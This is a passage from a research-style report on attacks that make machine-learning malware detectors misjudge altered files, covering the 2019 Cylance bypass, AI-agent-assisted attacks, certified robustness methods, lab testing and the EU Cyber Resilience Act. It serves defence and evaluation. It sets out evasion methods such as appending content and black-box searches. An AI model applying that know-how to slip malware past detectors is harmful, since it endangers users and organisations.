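In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to make CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, classify malicious files as benign. The product used a neural network to judge programs. Skylight's researchers had studied the model and found a simple alteration that worked on most malware and did not require rewriting it.

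The CERT Coordination Center's public security notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives two success rates for the bypass. Skylight reported that about 85% of the malicious files it tested evaded detection, while Cylance's internal tests found 50%. The notice gives neither side's sample size or method of choosing files, so the gap is hard to explain. CERT's analysts thought the difference mattered little, since an attacker would need little effort at either rate, and judged that unskilled attackers could use the method. Like the generic methods from the evasion contests, it was reusable, so the average number of queries per file would be a poor measure of it.

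BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed an issue that could bypass the product's anti-malware component. A few days later, on 21 July, it said that the technique was not universal and affected one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* treated this as an attempt to play the problem down. The vendor's distinction between a component and the product is fair, as the Gmail study shows, but a measured evasion rate for the complete product would have made it more convincing.

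Cylance corrected its cloud scoring within three days and soon began sending new software to customers' machines. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company told CERT that it had fully fixed the vulnerability.

CERT's analysts were less sure. They expected the update to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for manipulation. They based this second judgment on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files restricts an attacker more than in those fields. Later experiments on Windows programs mostly support their view.

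They advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with general toolkits for generating adversarial examples. The first recommendation has held up well, but the second is incomplete because such toolkits mostly alter the numbers a model receives. In the 2026 drift study, hardening models against that kind of change gave no clear protection against altered files that still worked.

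Cylance learned of the problem on the day Skylight published it, whereas the Gmail team knew before the first live test. Cylance repaired its product so quickly that, by the time CERT issued its notice on 1 August, the published 85% rate applied to a version that had already been replaced. Test reports on live products should therefore give the date and version with every number.

### Whether criminals attack the model

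Skylight's researchers were testers, and CERT's notice records no criminal use of their method, which is typical of the published record. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws attention to the gap between academic attacks and what criminals do. A gradient shows how the model's score would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and computing it normally requires the model's parameters. The paper's six authors, who come from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton, argue that abundant real-world evidence points to attackers using simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning.

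Their published case material is about phishing, and includes 100 web pages that evaded a detector and an analysis of entries to the phishing part of the 2021 evasion contest. A web page is much easier to change without breaking than a program, so the evidence applies only partly to malware.

A paper by other researchers, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), makes the same argument about systems that watch network traffic for intrusions. It argues that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical threat. Part of its reasoning is that outsiders can't easily query a network detector. That doesn't apply to antivirus software, which anyone can buy and test files against in private.

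Nasr and colleagues accept that model-specific attacks are rare in practice. The usual explanation is that attackers nearly always have an easier way to reach the same goal. They present Gmail as an exception, arguing that fooling its file-type model was easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. Their single demonstration only partly supports this, because the attack also had to get past signatures, extension rules and older type identifiers.

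White-box gradient attacks have been rare so far, so they are a poor guide for a vendor that wants to forecast next month's attacks. Their rarity doesn't matter if the vendor wants to know how bad attacks could get. It also doesn't affect most black-box tests. MAB-Malware and GAMMA, for example, compute no gradients, and a criminal with a purchased copy of the product could search in the same way. The Cylance case shows that an attack can be simple to use even if finding it took close study of the model. A criminal who bought such a method would appear to be using simple tactics.

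### Malware that every engine missed at first

The EMBER2024 challenge set gives some direct evidence of malware that got past detectors in the wild. It consists of 6,315 malicious files that every VirusTotal engine missed at first. Joyce and colleagues collected the files between September 2023 and December 2024. They obtained the first verdicts within 24 hours of each file's submission and labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it in a scan at least 30 days later.

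They trained a separate model for each file type and tested it on the missed malware mixed with benign files. The scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| File type | Missed files | Share of the test that was malicious | Score on usual test files | Score with missed malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .NET programs | 805 | 2.6% | 0.998 | 0.854 |
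| PDF documents | 805 | 11.8% | 0.993 | 0.784 |
| 32-bit Windows programs | 3,225 | 1.8% | 0.999 | 0.665 |
| Linux programs | 386 | 11.4% | 0.993 | 0.601 |
| 64-bit Windows programs | 814 | 1.3% | 0.999 | 0.465 |
| Android apps | 256 | 1.1% | 0.988 | 0.237 |

The scores fall for every file type, but ranking the types by difficulty is risky. The Android and 64-bit Windows tests had the smallest shares of malicious files, which by itself lowers their scores. The Android figure is especially uncertain because the test had only 256 malicious apps, so a few benign apps with very high scores can change it a lot. A general model trained on all file types scored 0.764 on the same files, although it did worse than the specialised model on ordinary Android files.

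The set may also be somewhat easier than it should be. It covers the whole collection period, including the year the training files came from. Joyce and colleagues kept near-duplicates of the missed files out of the training data, but only those from the same week, so a model could have trained on a near-duplicate from another week.

Unlike an evasion in an adversarial test, a missed file here has no detected original to compare it with. Some of these files may have been missed because they were new or used ordinary packing. The verdicts also came from VirusTotal, so an installed product might have blocked some of the files when they ran. The challenge set is still valuable because it contains changes that real malware authors made, including some that no testing framework includes. A vendor can use it to check whether hardening against a framework's altered files also helps against the files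 in this set.

### What AI-assisted attackers did in 2026

The claim that attackers stick to simple methods rests on economics that cheap automation could change. In a November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks it had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers took software built by security professionals for authorised testing and ran it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

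The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability they couldn't have had otherwise. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. The agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the view that attackers prefer easy methods. Similarly, in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to raise attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

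This evidence bears only indirectly on malware detectors. The NCSC's examples are forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces, and Martin's account of the post mentions no files altered to fool an antivirus model. But a black-box evasion search also works by repeated trial and error. If agents make it cheap to run such a search against a purchased copy of a product, the low query limits in many published tests will understate how many queries an ordinary criminal can make.

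The agency also found the new tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be stealthier. An evasion search against a vendor's servers is noisy in the same way, while a search on a private copy of the product is quiet unless the product sends suspicious files back to the vendor.

Conditions are also changing quickly, so a review of attacker behaviour from 2022, or even early 2026, may be a poor guide to a product's risk next year. Three weeks before the post, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were finding far more weaknesses with AI's help, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

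### What field data misses

Records of real attacks include only those that someone noticed, so the most successful evasions are the most likely to be missing. EMBER2024's challenge set, for example, excludes malicious files that nobody submitted to VirusTotal and files that fewer than five unrelated products eventually flagged.

The AI company Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones more in how well they coordinate their tools than in technical skill. The sample has a similar gap because it contains only people whom Anthropic caught on its own service. It leaves out attackers who ran open models on their own machines, which the NCSC describes as a common arrangement.

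Field data also rarely includes the total needed to calculate a rate. The NCSC gives no count of attempts for the marked rise it reports. Dividing EMBER2024's 6,315 missed files by its 1.6 million other malicious files wouldn't give a miss rate, because Joyce and colleagues collected as many missed files as they could but capped the others at a fixed number per week.

Finally, an analyst can seldom tell from a captured file how its author made it. The analyst may find unused material in a program without knowing whether the author was trying to fool a model, defeat a signature or hide the program from a human reader. Failed attempts, which would show how long the author searched, usually stay on the author's machine. For these reasons, the lack of documented gradient attacks on malware detectors is weak evidence that nobody has tried them, but better evidence that most criminals have not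 needed them.

Vendors could narrow some of these gaps with data they already hold. A vendor could store its first verdict on every new file from customers' machines, scan the files again after 30 days or more, and publish the share of malware it missed at first. Unlike the VirusTotal collection, these figures would have a known denominator and cover the whole product. They would still leave out malware the vendor never recognised.

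## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

A test can prove that a detector is evadable but not that it isn't, because the tester tries only some of the possible alterations. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration of a stated kind can change the detector's verdict on a particular file.

### What a certificate proves

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, write the guarantee as f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x), where f is the detector, x is the file, and N(x) is the set of altered versions that the certificate covers. If N(x) includes every file within 128 single-byte edits of a 10-kilobyte program, it contains more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files. A search with 500 queries tests almost none of them, whereas a proof covers them all, including files that no longer run.

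A certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so a malicious file that the detector wrongly passes may also have one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and certifies against changes of a given size. The verdict on a file without a certificate may still be stable, since the proof may be too weak to cover it.

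### Certificates by voting

A voting detector cuts a file into pieces, classifies each piece separately and labels the file by majority vote. Suppose it cuts a file into 100 pieces and classifies 80 as malicious and 20 as benign. Changing a piece can flip at most one vote, so after 29 changes the malicious votes still lead by at least 51 to 49. A thirtieth change could force a tie. An appended piece can add a benign vote but leaves the malicious votes unchanged, so after 59 appended pieces the malicious votes still lead by at least 80 to 79. In general, an attacker who changes *a* pieces and appends *b* pieces can't overturn the majority as long as 2*a* + *b* < 60.

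This argument holds for any model and any content the attacker writes, but it assumes that each change affects only the piece it is made in. Without special handling, insertions break that assumption, because one byte inserted near the start of a file shifts every later byte by one position and so changes every later piece.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by padding the file's headers and sections with zeros before cutting it, so that each fills a whole number of pieces. Inserted content then occupies pieces of its own. If pieces are z bytes long, overwriting p consecutive bytes touches at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 of them. The malicious verdict is safe if

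n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ

where n_m and n_b are the numbers of malicious and benign votes. For insertions the condition is n_m ≥ n_b + Δ. It depends on the padding, because an insertion that spilled into an existing piece could cost two votes there. Ties count as malicious, which stretches the limits in the example from 29 and 59 pieces to 30 and 60. With 512-byte pieces, the example file would be about 51 kilobytes long, and its certificate would cover any single overwrite of up to 14,848 bytes.

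Gibert and colleagues built voting versions of three neural networks and tested them on Windows programs newer than the training files. The table gives the certified accuracy of the MalConv version with 512-byte pieces.

| Size of the change, relative to the file | Bytes overwritten | Bytes inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
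| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | | 43.1% |
| 100% | | 0% |

The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker controls half the votes, which requires overwriting half the file or inserting as much data as it already contains. Short files are the easiest to flip because they have few votes. A 10,000-byte program cut into 4,096-byte pieces has only three votes, so a change that touches two of the pieces can decide the result.

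Voting slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 97.0% to 96.1% for MalConv and from 98.7% to 96.2% for a second network. These figures come from majority voting, not from a fixed false positive rate.

Certificates also give a lower bound on detection, which a test alone cannot. When Gibert and colleagues attacked 500 malicious files with a combination of several content changes, the voting version of MalConv still detected 85.2% of them and had certificates for 81.6%. The strongest possible attack within the same limits would therefore leave detection between those two figures. The undefended MalConv detected 33.0%, and the test doesn't show how much lower a better attack could push that rate.

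Gibert and colleagues, however, capped how much benign content the GAMMA attack could insert, and they used no program larger than one megabyte. In the original tests of GAMMA, the attack added an average of 1.2 megabytes when the penalty on file growth was lightest. An addition of that size would void the certificate of every file in Gibert's study.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote, but over the model's classifications of many randomly altered copies of the whole file. Huang and colleagues create the copies by deleting each byte with a fixed probability p, 99.5% in their preferred setting. They train the model on files shortened in the same way.

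The guarantee rests on how rarely a small change survives the deletion. If an attacker edits r bytes, the chance that a random copy contains none of them is pʳ, and on such copies the model can't notice the attack. Let μ be the share of all possible copies that vote malicious. The attacker can lower μ by at most 1 − pʳ, so a majority remains as long as

μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ ½

With p = 99.5%, this gives a certificate of 138 bytes for a unanimous vote, the maximum under a simple majority, and 101 bytes if 90% of copies vote malicious. Deleting more bytes raises the limit but leaves the model less data to classify. Increasing the deletion rate to 99.9% raised the median certificate from 137 to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 96.5% to 83.7%.

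The guarantee is probabilistic because a file of n bytes has 2ⁿ possible sets of surviving bytes, too many to compute μ exactly. Huang and colleagues instead sample about a thousand copies and calculate a lower confidence bound for μ. With probability at most α, which the tester chooses, the sample makes the bound too high and the certificate may be wrong. At α = 1%, a batch of 10,000 certificates would contain up to 100 invalid ones on average. This uncertainty comes entirely from the sampling, not the attacker's skill. Voting over fixed pieces avoids it because the detector counts every piece.

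The smoothed version of MalConv reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. Its accuracy on ordinary files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the plain network. On a second dataset, from VirusTotal, its accuracy was 86.9% and its median certificate was only 68 bytes.

These certificates are small: the 137-byte median is about 0.06% of a file. Huang and colleagues point out that 83% of the matches they got from one set of signature rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so edits of that size are enough to defeat many signatures. Gibert and colleagues object that attacks on learning-based detectors commonly add thousands of bytes. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks, the smoothed model resisted four of them better than any alternative they tested. Four of the six attacks changed files by far more than the certificates cover, so any evidence of robustness to them comes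 from testing and not from the mathematical guarantee.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) smooths a file's EMBER features instead of its bytes. The method makes 50 copies of the feature vector, blanks out a random fifth of the feature groups in each, adds noise to some of the rest, and takes a majority vote. Even a unanimous vote of 50 copies shows only, with 95% confidence, that at least about 93% of all possible copies would agree. The more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers changes to the features, which a tester can't easily translate into changes to real files.

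### Detectors whose score can only rise

Voting and smoothing certify a detector's verdict on a file against changes up to a certain size. A monotone detector's malicious score can never fall when an attacker adds content. This guarantee has no size limit, but it covers only certain kinds of change, typically additions.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Inria in France and CISPA in Germany, formally defines monotonicity for feature mappings and scoring functions. Let P ≤ P′ mean that the changes available to an attacker can turn program P into program P′. The feature mapping φ is monotone if P ≤ P′ implies that every feature of P′ is at least as large as the same feature of P. The scoring function f is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the score.

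Suppose the detector flags P, so that f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, where τ is the detection threshold, and let P′ be any version the attacker can reach. Because the features are monotone, φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). Because the score is monotone, f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). The score of P′ is therefore also at least τ, and the detector flags it, however many changes the attacker made.

The guarantee requires both a monotone model and features that the changes in M cannot lower. EMBER features include proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs, and added content can lower a proportion, so a monotone model that uses these features has no guarantee. The researchers also prove a converse, that any detector able to resist every change in M is equivalent to a monotone detector with suitably reprocessed features. The approach is therefore general, but the proof doesn't show developers how to find good features.

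The drawback of a monotone model is that signs of benignness can't lower a file's score. If a library appears mostly in legitimate software, an ordinary model can lower the score of files that contain it, but a monotone model can't, even for legitimate programs, because an attacker could add the library to malware. A benign program that contains every feature of some malicious program must also score at least as high as that program.

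The Inria and CISPA researchers tested this trade-off with 40 hand-picked features that are hard to reduce, such as the number of imported functions. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious files per model. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

| Features | Model | AUC | Files that resisted all eight attacks |
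| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hand-picked | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |

Both models in the last two rows resisted every attack, but only the monotone trees have a proof of robustness. These eight attacks might still succeed against the neural network about 1.5% of the time, even though none did in 200 files, and a different attack might succeed much more often. The monotone trees' AUC was 16 points lower than that of ordinary trees on the same features. The researchers don't report detection at a fixed false positive rate. AUC averages over all rates, including many that no vendor would accept, so the loss at a realistic rate could be larger or smaller.

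### A cheaper monotone design

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone Android malware detector that loses less accuracy. It treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A neural network turns each string into 200 numbers. MalSets keeps the largest value in each position across the app's strings, then adds these maximums up using weights that can't be negative. Adding a string can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the total.

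The network that reads individual strings has no such constraint, which leaves MalSets freer to learn than earlier monotone models. MalSets can also use strings that first appeared after training, whereas most detectors of this kind use only a fixed list. Using more strings gives a detector more ways to tell malware from benign apps. With a list of 10,000 strings, 32% of malicious apps had no visible feature that would force a monotone detector to score them above some benign app. With all strings visible, the share fell to 3%.

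Herzog and colleagues tested the detectors on apps from 30 months, retraining them each month on 400 newly labelled apps. Attackers could insert up to 100 fragments of benign code into each malicious app. In the attack shown in the table, the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

| Model | F1 without the constraint | Evasion without it | F1 when monotone | Evasion when monotone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
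| Linear model | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 0% |
| Simple neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets still loses a fifth of its F1 score, but the monotone version matches ordinary boosted trees. The monotonicity constraint must cover every step that could lower the detector's score. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of the simple network, its F1 score fell to 17.5 out of 100 and the attack still succeeded every time.

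An F1 score limits the possible false positive rates but doesn't determine one. About 9.5% of the test apps were malicious, so a score of 38.4 could mean catching 26% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, or 50% at about 12%. The unconstrained version's score of 48.1 could mean catching 35% at 1%, or 50% at about 6%. These are rough conversions of an average over many months, but they show that even the better model would miss most malware at a false positive rate users might tolerate.

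### Changes outside the assumptions

The usefulness of a certificate depends on its assumptions about the attacker. Herzog and colleagues assume that attackers only add material. They acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features but leave both out of scope, arguing that nobody has yet solved how to remove malicious features without breaking the malware. This argument is weaker for obfuscation, which can hide a feature from a static detector while the program keeps the corresponding function. Packing hides much of a program at once in this way.

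The Inria and CISPA researchers observe that removing an imported function requires the malware's source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have. The assumption that attackers cannot remove imported functions therefore fits people who rent malware better than those who write it, since the writers have the source code.

They also tried to learn the attacker's abilities from examples. Their framework, ERDALT, uses altered files to find combinations of features that none of the observed changes lowers. For instance, if an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, one count falls and another rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER features, and 96.0% of files resisted all the attacks. Its proof requires that the training examples include every effect the attacker's changes can have, and that there are finitely many such effects.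 Those conditions evidently didn't hold, even for the kinds of attacks it had trained on, since 4% of the files evaded detection.

Voting certificates are instead weak against changes scattered through the file. Each edit can straddle the boundary between two pieces, so the formula counts at least two pieces as changed, even for an edit of a few bytes. In the example with 80 malicious votes, 15 scattered edits use up the whole guarantee. An attack that rewrites code in many places can exceed the certificate's limit with far fewer changed bytes than one that overwrites a single block, and packing changes nearly every piece. Smoothing certificates cover any kind of edit, scattered or not, but only up to about a hundred bytes at the settings that preserve accuracy.

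### Certified models in EXE-Bench

The 24 certified models in *EXE-Bench* apply six voting or smoothing schemes to each of four neural networks. Ponte and colleagues kept majority voting for these models instead of tuning them to a 1% false positive rate, because changing their output might interfere with the certification.

A developer can tune a voting model to a chosen false positive rate and recalculate the certificates, although requiring a larger share of malicious votes shrinks them. Huang and colleagues built adjustable thresholds into their method and proved that the certificates remain valid. By favouring the malicious class, they raised its median certificate to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. Adjustable thresholds also work with fixed pieces. If the detector in the worked example flagged any file with at least 30% malicious votes, its certificate would cover 50 changed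 pieces or 166 appended ones. At a 70% threshold, it would cover only 10 changed pieces or 14 appended ones.

| Network | Resistance, plain version | Resistance, six certified versions | Overall score, plain version | Overall score, six certified versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.65 |
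| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.19 to 0.67 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.67 |

Certification lowered resistance in all 12 versions of the two stronger networks and raised it in 11 of the 12 versions of the two weaker ones. The best certified model, a version of BBDnn that votes over fixed-size pieces, came third overall, with an F1 score of 0.96 on held-out files. Several of the models that vote over pieces were faster than the plain networks. The smoothed models were the slowest in the benchmark.

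The low resistance scores are consistent with the certificates, because the benchmark's strongest attacks added megabytes, far more than the smoothing certificates cover. Ponte and colleagues didn't measure certified accuracy, since the random-deletion models alone would have needed about 4,000 copies of each file. A buyer therefore can't tell from the benchmark how large the models' guarantees are.

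The scores seem to conflict with those of Gibert and colleagues, whose voting version of MalConv still detected 96.2% of malware under GAMMA. Differences in the tests probably explain much of the gap. Gibert and colleagues capped the added content and used 512-byte pieces, while *EXE-Bench* let GAMMA add as much as it could and used much larger pieces in at least some versions. Gibert and two of his co-authors also worked on *EXE-Bench*, which ranked their kind of defence below the plain version of the strongest network, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the gap.

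## What antivirus test labs and European rules check

Customers choosing antivirus software usually see awards from test laboratories, and rarely an evasion rate or a robustness certificate. Once new European Union rules take full effect in December 2027, they will also see a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The best-known awards and the draft standard behind the mark cover many useful checks, but neither calls for a search for altered files that fool the detector's model.

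### What a lab award certifies

Independent labs such as AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria install complete antivirus products on Windows machines and keep the machines online so that the products' cloud engines work. They expose every product to the same recent malware, including live malicious web pages. If a product misses a file in a scan, the lab can run the file to see whether another layer of the product stops it.

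The labs also measure false alarms and how much a product slows the computer down. AV-TEST has long given products up to six points each for protection, performance and usability (mostly false alarms), and has certified those that score at least 10 of the 18 points. A good performance score can therefore make up for a mediocre protection score. AV-Comparatives lowers the award of a product that raises too many false alarms.

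An award shows that one version of a product, on particular dates, stopped a large share of the malware then in circulation. Small differences between products mean little. If one product misses two of 400 test cases and another misses six, the gap is one percentage point, which chance could produce. Even a product that misses none of the 400 could have a true miss rate of about 0.75%.

Criminals had probably altered some of the malware in these tests to avoid detection, so the results include some evasion. The tests don't measure what happens when an attacker with a copy of the product keeps changing a file until the product no longer detects it.

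Labs do build some attacks themselves. AV-Comparatives has run a separate test in which its staff prepare a small set of targeted attacks using the kinds of tools professional penetration testers use. Vendors haven't seen these attacks in advance, which makes the test harder than one that uses malware already in circulation. But the lab runs the same set against every product, and it records a blocked attack as a success for the product instead of altering the attack and trying again.

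Products are easy to compare when they all face the same cases. In an adaptive test, where the tester changes the attack in response to the product's verdicts, each product would face different files, and its result would depend on how much effort the tester put into it. A lab could reduce that problem by giving every product the same query budget, but repeated runs on installed products would still be slow. Labs also do private work for vendors and may not publish the methods, so some may run adaptive tests even though these public schemes don't include them.

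### What AMTSO's protocol covers

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, is an industry body whose members include vendors and testers. Its main standard, the Testing Protocol Standard, governs how a tester runs and discloses a test. The tester announces the test, publishes a plan and lets vendors comment.

SecureIQLab's 2026 test of products that guard AI applications shows the process. The test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), is dated 4 March. According to AMTSO's public listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the lab notified vendors on 23 March, began testing on 4 April and published on 20 July. In the plan, the lab states that it designed the test to comply with version 1.3 of the protocol and that it alone is responsible for the plan's content.

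AMTSO compliance therefore means that the tester followed a fair and open procedure, but it doesn't measure how difficult the attacks were. One compliant test could use a handful of well-known samples and another could use thousands of altered files, so a buyer has to read the test plans to find out which attacks each one used.

Advance notice, 12 days in this case, also gives vendors time to prepare. This could distort a test with a fixed set of attacks if vendors can guess the attacks. It matters less for an adaptive test, because the search works against whatever version the vendor is running, and any real improvement should count in the vendor's favour.

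### What AMTSO says about samples made for a test

AMTSO's list of publications, *Documents*, includes two papers from 2009, one on creating samples and one on checking that samples are valid, and a 2012 paper on selecting samples. All three came years before the first wave of automated evasion studies. AMTSO published guidelines on testing protection against targeted attacks in 2016. No title on the list refers to attacks on a learned model.

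On 2 September 2026, AMTSO adopted its newest guidance, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which covers products that protect AI agents. These agents are systems in which an AI model can read files, call other software and act for a user. The draft that members reviewed in June excludes ordinary malware-protection tests unless they form part of a claim to protect agents, but many of its rules would suit those tests too.

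The draft accepts public attacks, attacks from researchers and attacks that testers create themselves, provided that the tester documents where they came from. If vendors supply attacks, the tester should avoid giving too much weight to those from any one vendor. These rules would let an antivirus lab use altered files while giving readers a way to judge the selection.

A test case normally counts as valid only if the harm can occur when the security product is absent or switched off. This requirement serves the same purpose as a functionality check. The draft also recommends checking that the attack works both before and after the protected run, since a server the attack depends on may have gone offline in between.

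Another rule deals with attacks that fail for reasons unrelated to the product. If the AI model itself refuses a harmful instruction, the tester records the refusal but doesn't credit the security product. An antivirus tester has the same problem when malware stays inactive in a virtual machine, because counting the file as blocked would make the product look better than it is.

AMTSO also separates attacks a product prevented from those it detected but let through, and has an "inconclusive" category for cases the tester can't settle. If results vary between runs, the tester should repeat the test and report the spread of outcomes. False alarms count too, because blocking normal work makes a product less useful, however many attacks it stops.

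Testers are also advised to avoid a set of attacks tailored to one vendor's design or one model. This is harder to reconcile with adaptive testing, which deliberately tailors attacks to each target. A lab can satisfy both aims by reporting results from a common set of files, to compare products, and from an adaptive search with the same budget for each product, to show how well each withstands attacks tailored to it.

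At least six of the draft's 14 contributors work for security vendors, including three from Gen Digital. Others work for labs such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. Vendors' advice is valuable because they know how their products fail, but they also have an interest in what tests measure.

On the same day, AMTSO adopted an update to its sandbox evaluation framework. The update covers how well a sandbox analyses a language model submitted as a suspicious sample, not attacks on the model inside a detector.

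### Antivirus software under the Cyber Resilience Act

Lab tests are voluntary, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements that manufacturers must meet to sell hardware and software in the EU. It puts antivirus software in the lower of its two classes of "important" products, because a failure could affect many other systems.

The product's class determines who checks it. A vendor of antivirus software may assess its own product if it fully applies a recognised European standard that covers the requirements, or if it has a suitable European cybersecurity certificate. Otherwise, an independent assessment body must examine either the product's design or the vendor's quality system. The content of the standard therefore matters, because a vendor that follows it may never need an outside assessor.

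| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 16 July to 15 September 2026 | ETSI's public enquiry on the draft antivirus standard |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' reporting duties begin |
| December 2027 | The Act takes full effect |

The reporting duties cover severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It is less clear whether they cover methods of evading a detector. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems to include a reusable bypass like the one found in Cylance's product in 2019, which the CERT Coordination Center treated as a vulnerability at the time. But if every missed file counted, vendors would have to report constantly, because all antivirus products miss some malware every day. It would be sensible to distinguish reusable methods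 from ordinary misses, though the definition doesn't do so.

The standard for antivirus software is one of 17 drafts for different types of product that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sent to 41 member organisations in the summer of 2026. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard remains voluntary.

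In April, ETSI aimed to publish the standards in the second half of 2026. CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards supporting the EU Cyber Resilience Act* put the approval process between September and November. Some national comment periods differed from ETSI's dates; Lithuania's, for example, ran until 8 October. The analysis below covers version 1.0.0, from July 2026, and comments may have led to changes since.

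### What the draft standard checks

ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (EN 304 619, 2026) contains 52 main requirements, plus annexes on cryptography and remote services. They cover topics such as secure default settings, software updates, access control, logging and the protection of stored data. For each one, the draft describes what an assessor should do, what counts as a pass and what evidence to keep.

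None of the 52 sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate, or requires a test with altered malware. This is because the draft considers detection functions "only to the extent that they influence the product's attack surface", along with a few related concerns such as the product's privileges and its dependence on outside data. It also leaves out the vendor's general infrastructure for analysing malware and creating signatures, where most vendors probably train their models.

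This focus is reasonable but limited. Antivirus software routinely opens hostile files, runs with extensive privileges and updates itself often, so a flaw in it can do more damage than much of the malware it blocks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The draft would require vendors, where technically feasible, to release updates in stages and to stop or reverse them when something goes wrong.

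The requirements also depend on where a product is used. The draft defines five settings, from a scanner built into a chat application to software protecting critical infrastructure, and assigns each a minimal, medium or high security profile. A higher profile has more requirements, but none of the added requirements measures detection.

Three of the assessments come close to testing it.

For one requirement, the assessor gives the product harmless files that look suspicious and checks that it examines them in isolation. The requirement describes an environment designed to both identify and contain malicious content, but the assessment checks only containment, so a product can pass without recognising any malware.

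In another, the assessor triggers events such as malware detections and checks that the product logs them. The product must detect some malware, but one well-known sample would be enough.

The third concerns legitimate files that a product wrongly blocks. Users must be able to reverse the block, and a product with a high security profile should, where feasible, rely on several independent signs before blocking. The assessor tests this with borderline cases and checks that the product does not block files when the evidence is weak.

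The draft has no matching check for borderline files that are malicious. An evasion search mostly produces such files, which score just below the threshold. A product that requires several signs before blocking a file may be easier to evade, since an attacker might only have to remove one of them. The effect would depend on how the vendor combines the signs. Preventing false alarms is a legitimate aim, but the draft gives an assessor no way to see how much malware detection the product gives up in exchange.

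### How the draft answers evasion

The draft's security analysis lists evasion as one of 23 threats, under the code TH5.2. The threat description covers malware that avoids detection by changing its own code or by running without a stored file. The draft lists six requirements meant to mitigate this threat.

| Requirement | What it demands | Effect on altered malware that the model judges benign |
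| --- | --- | --- |
| AAC-01 | Protection of the product against tampering | May stop the malware from disabling the product later |
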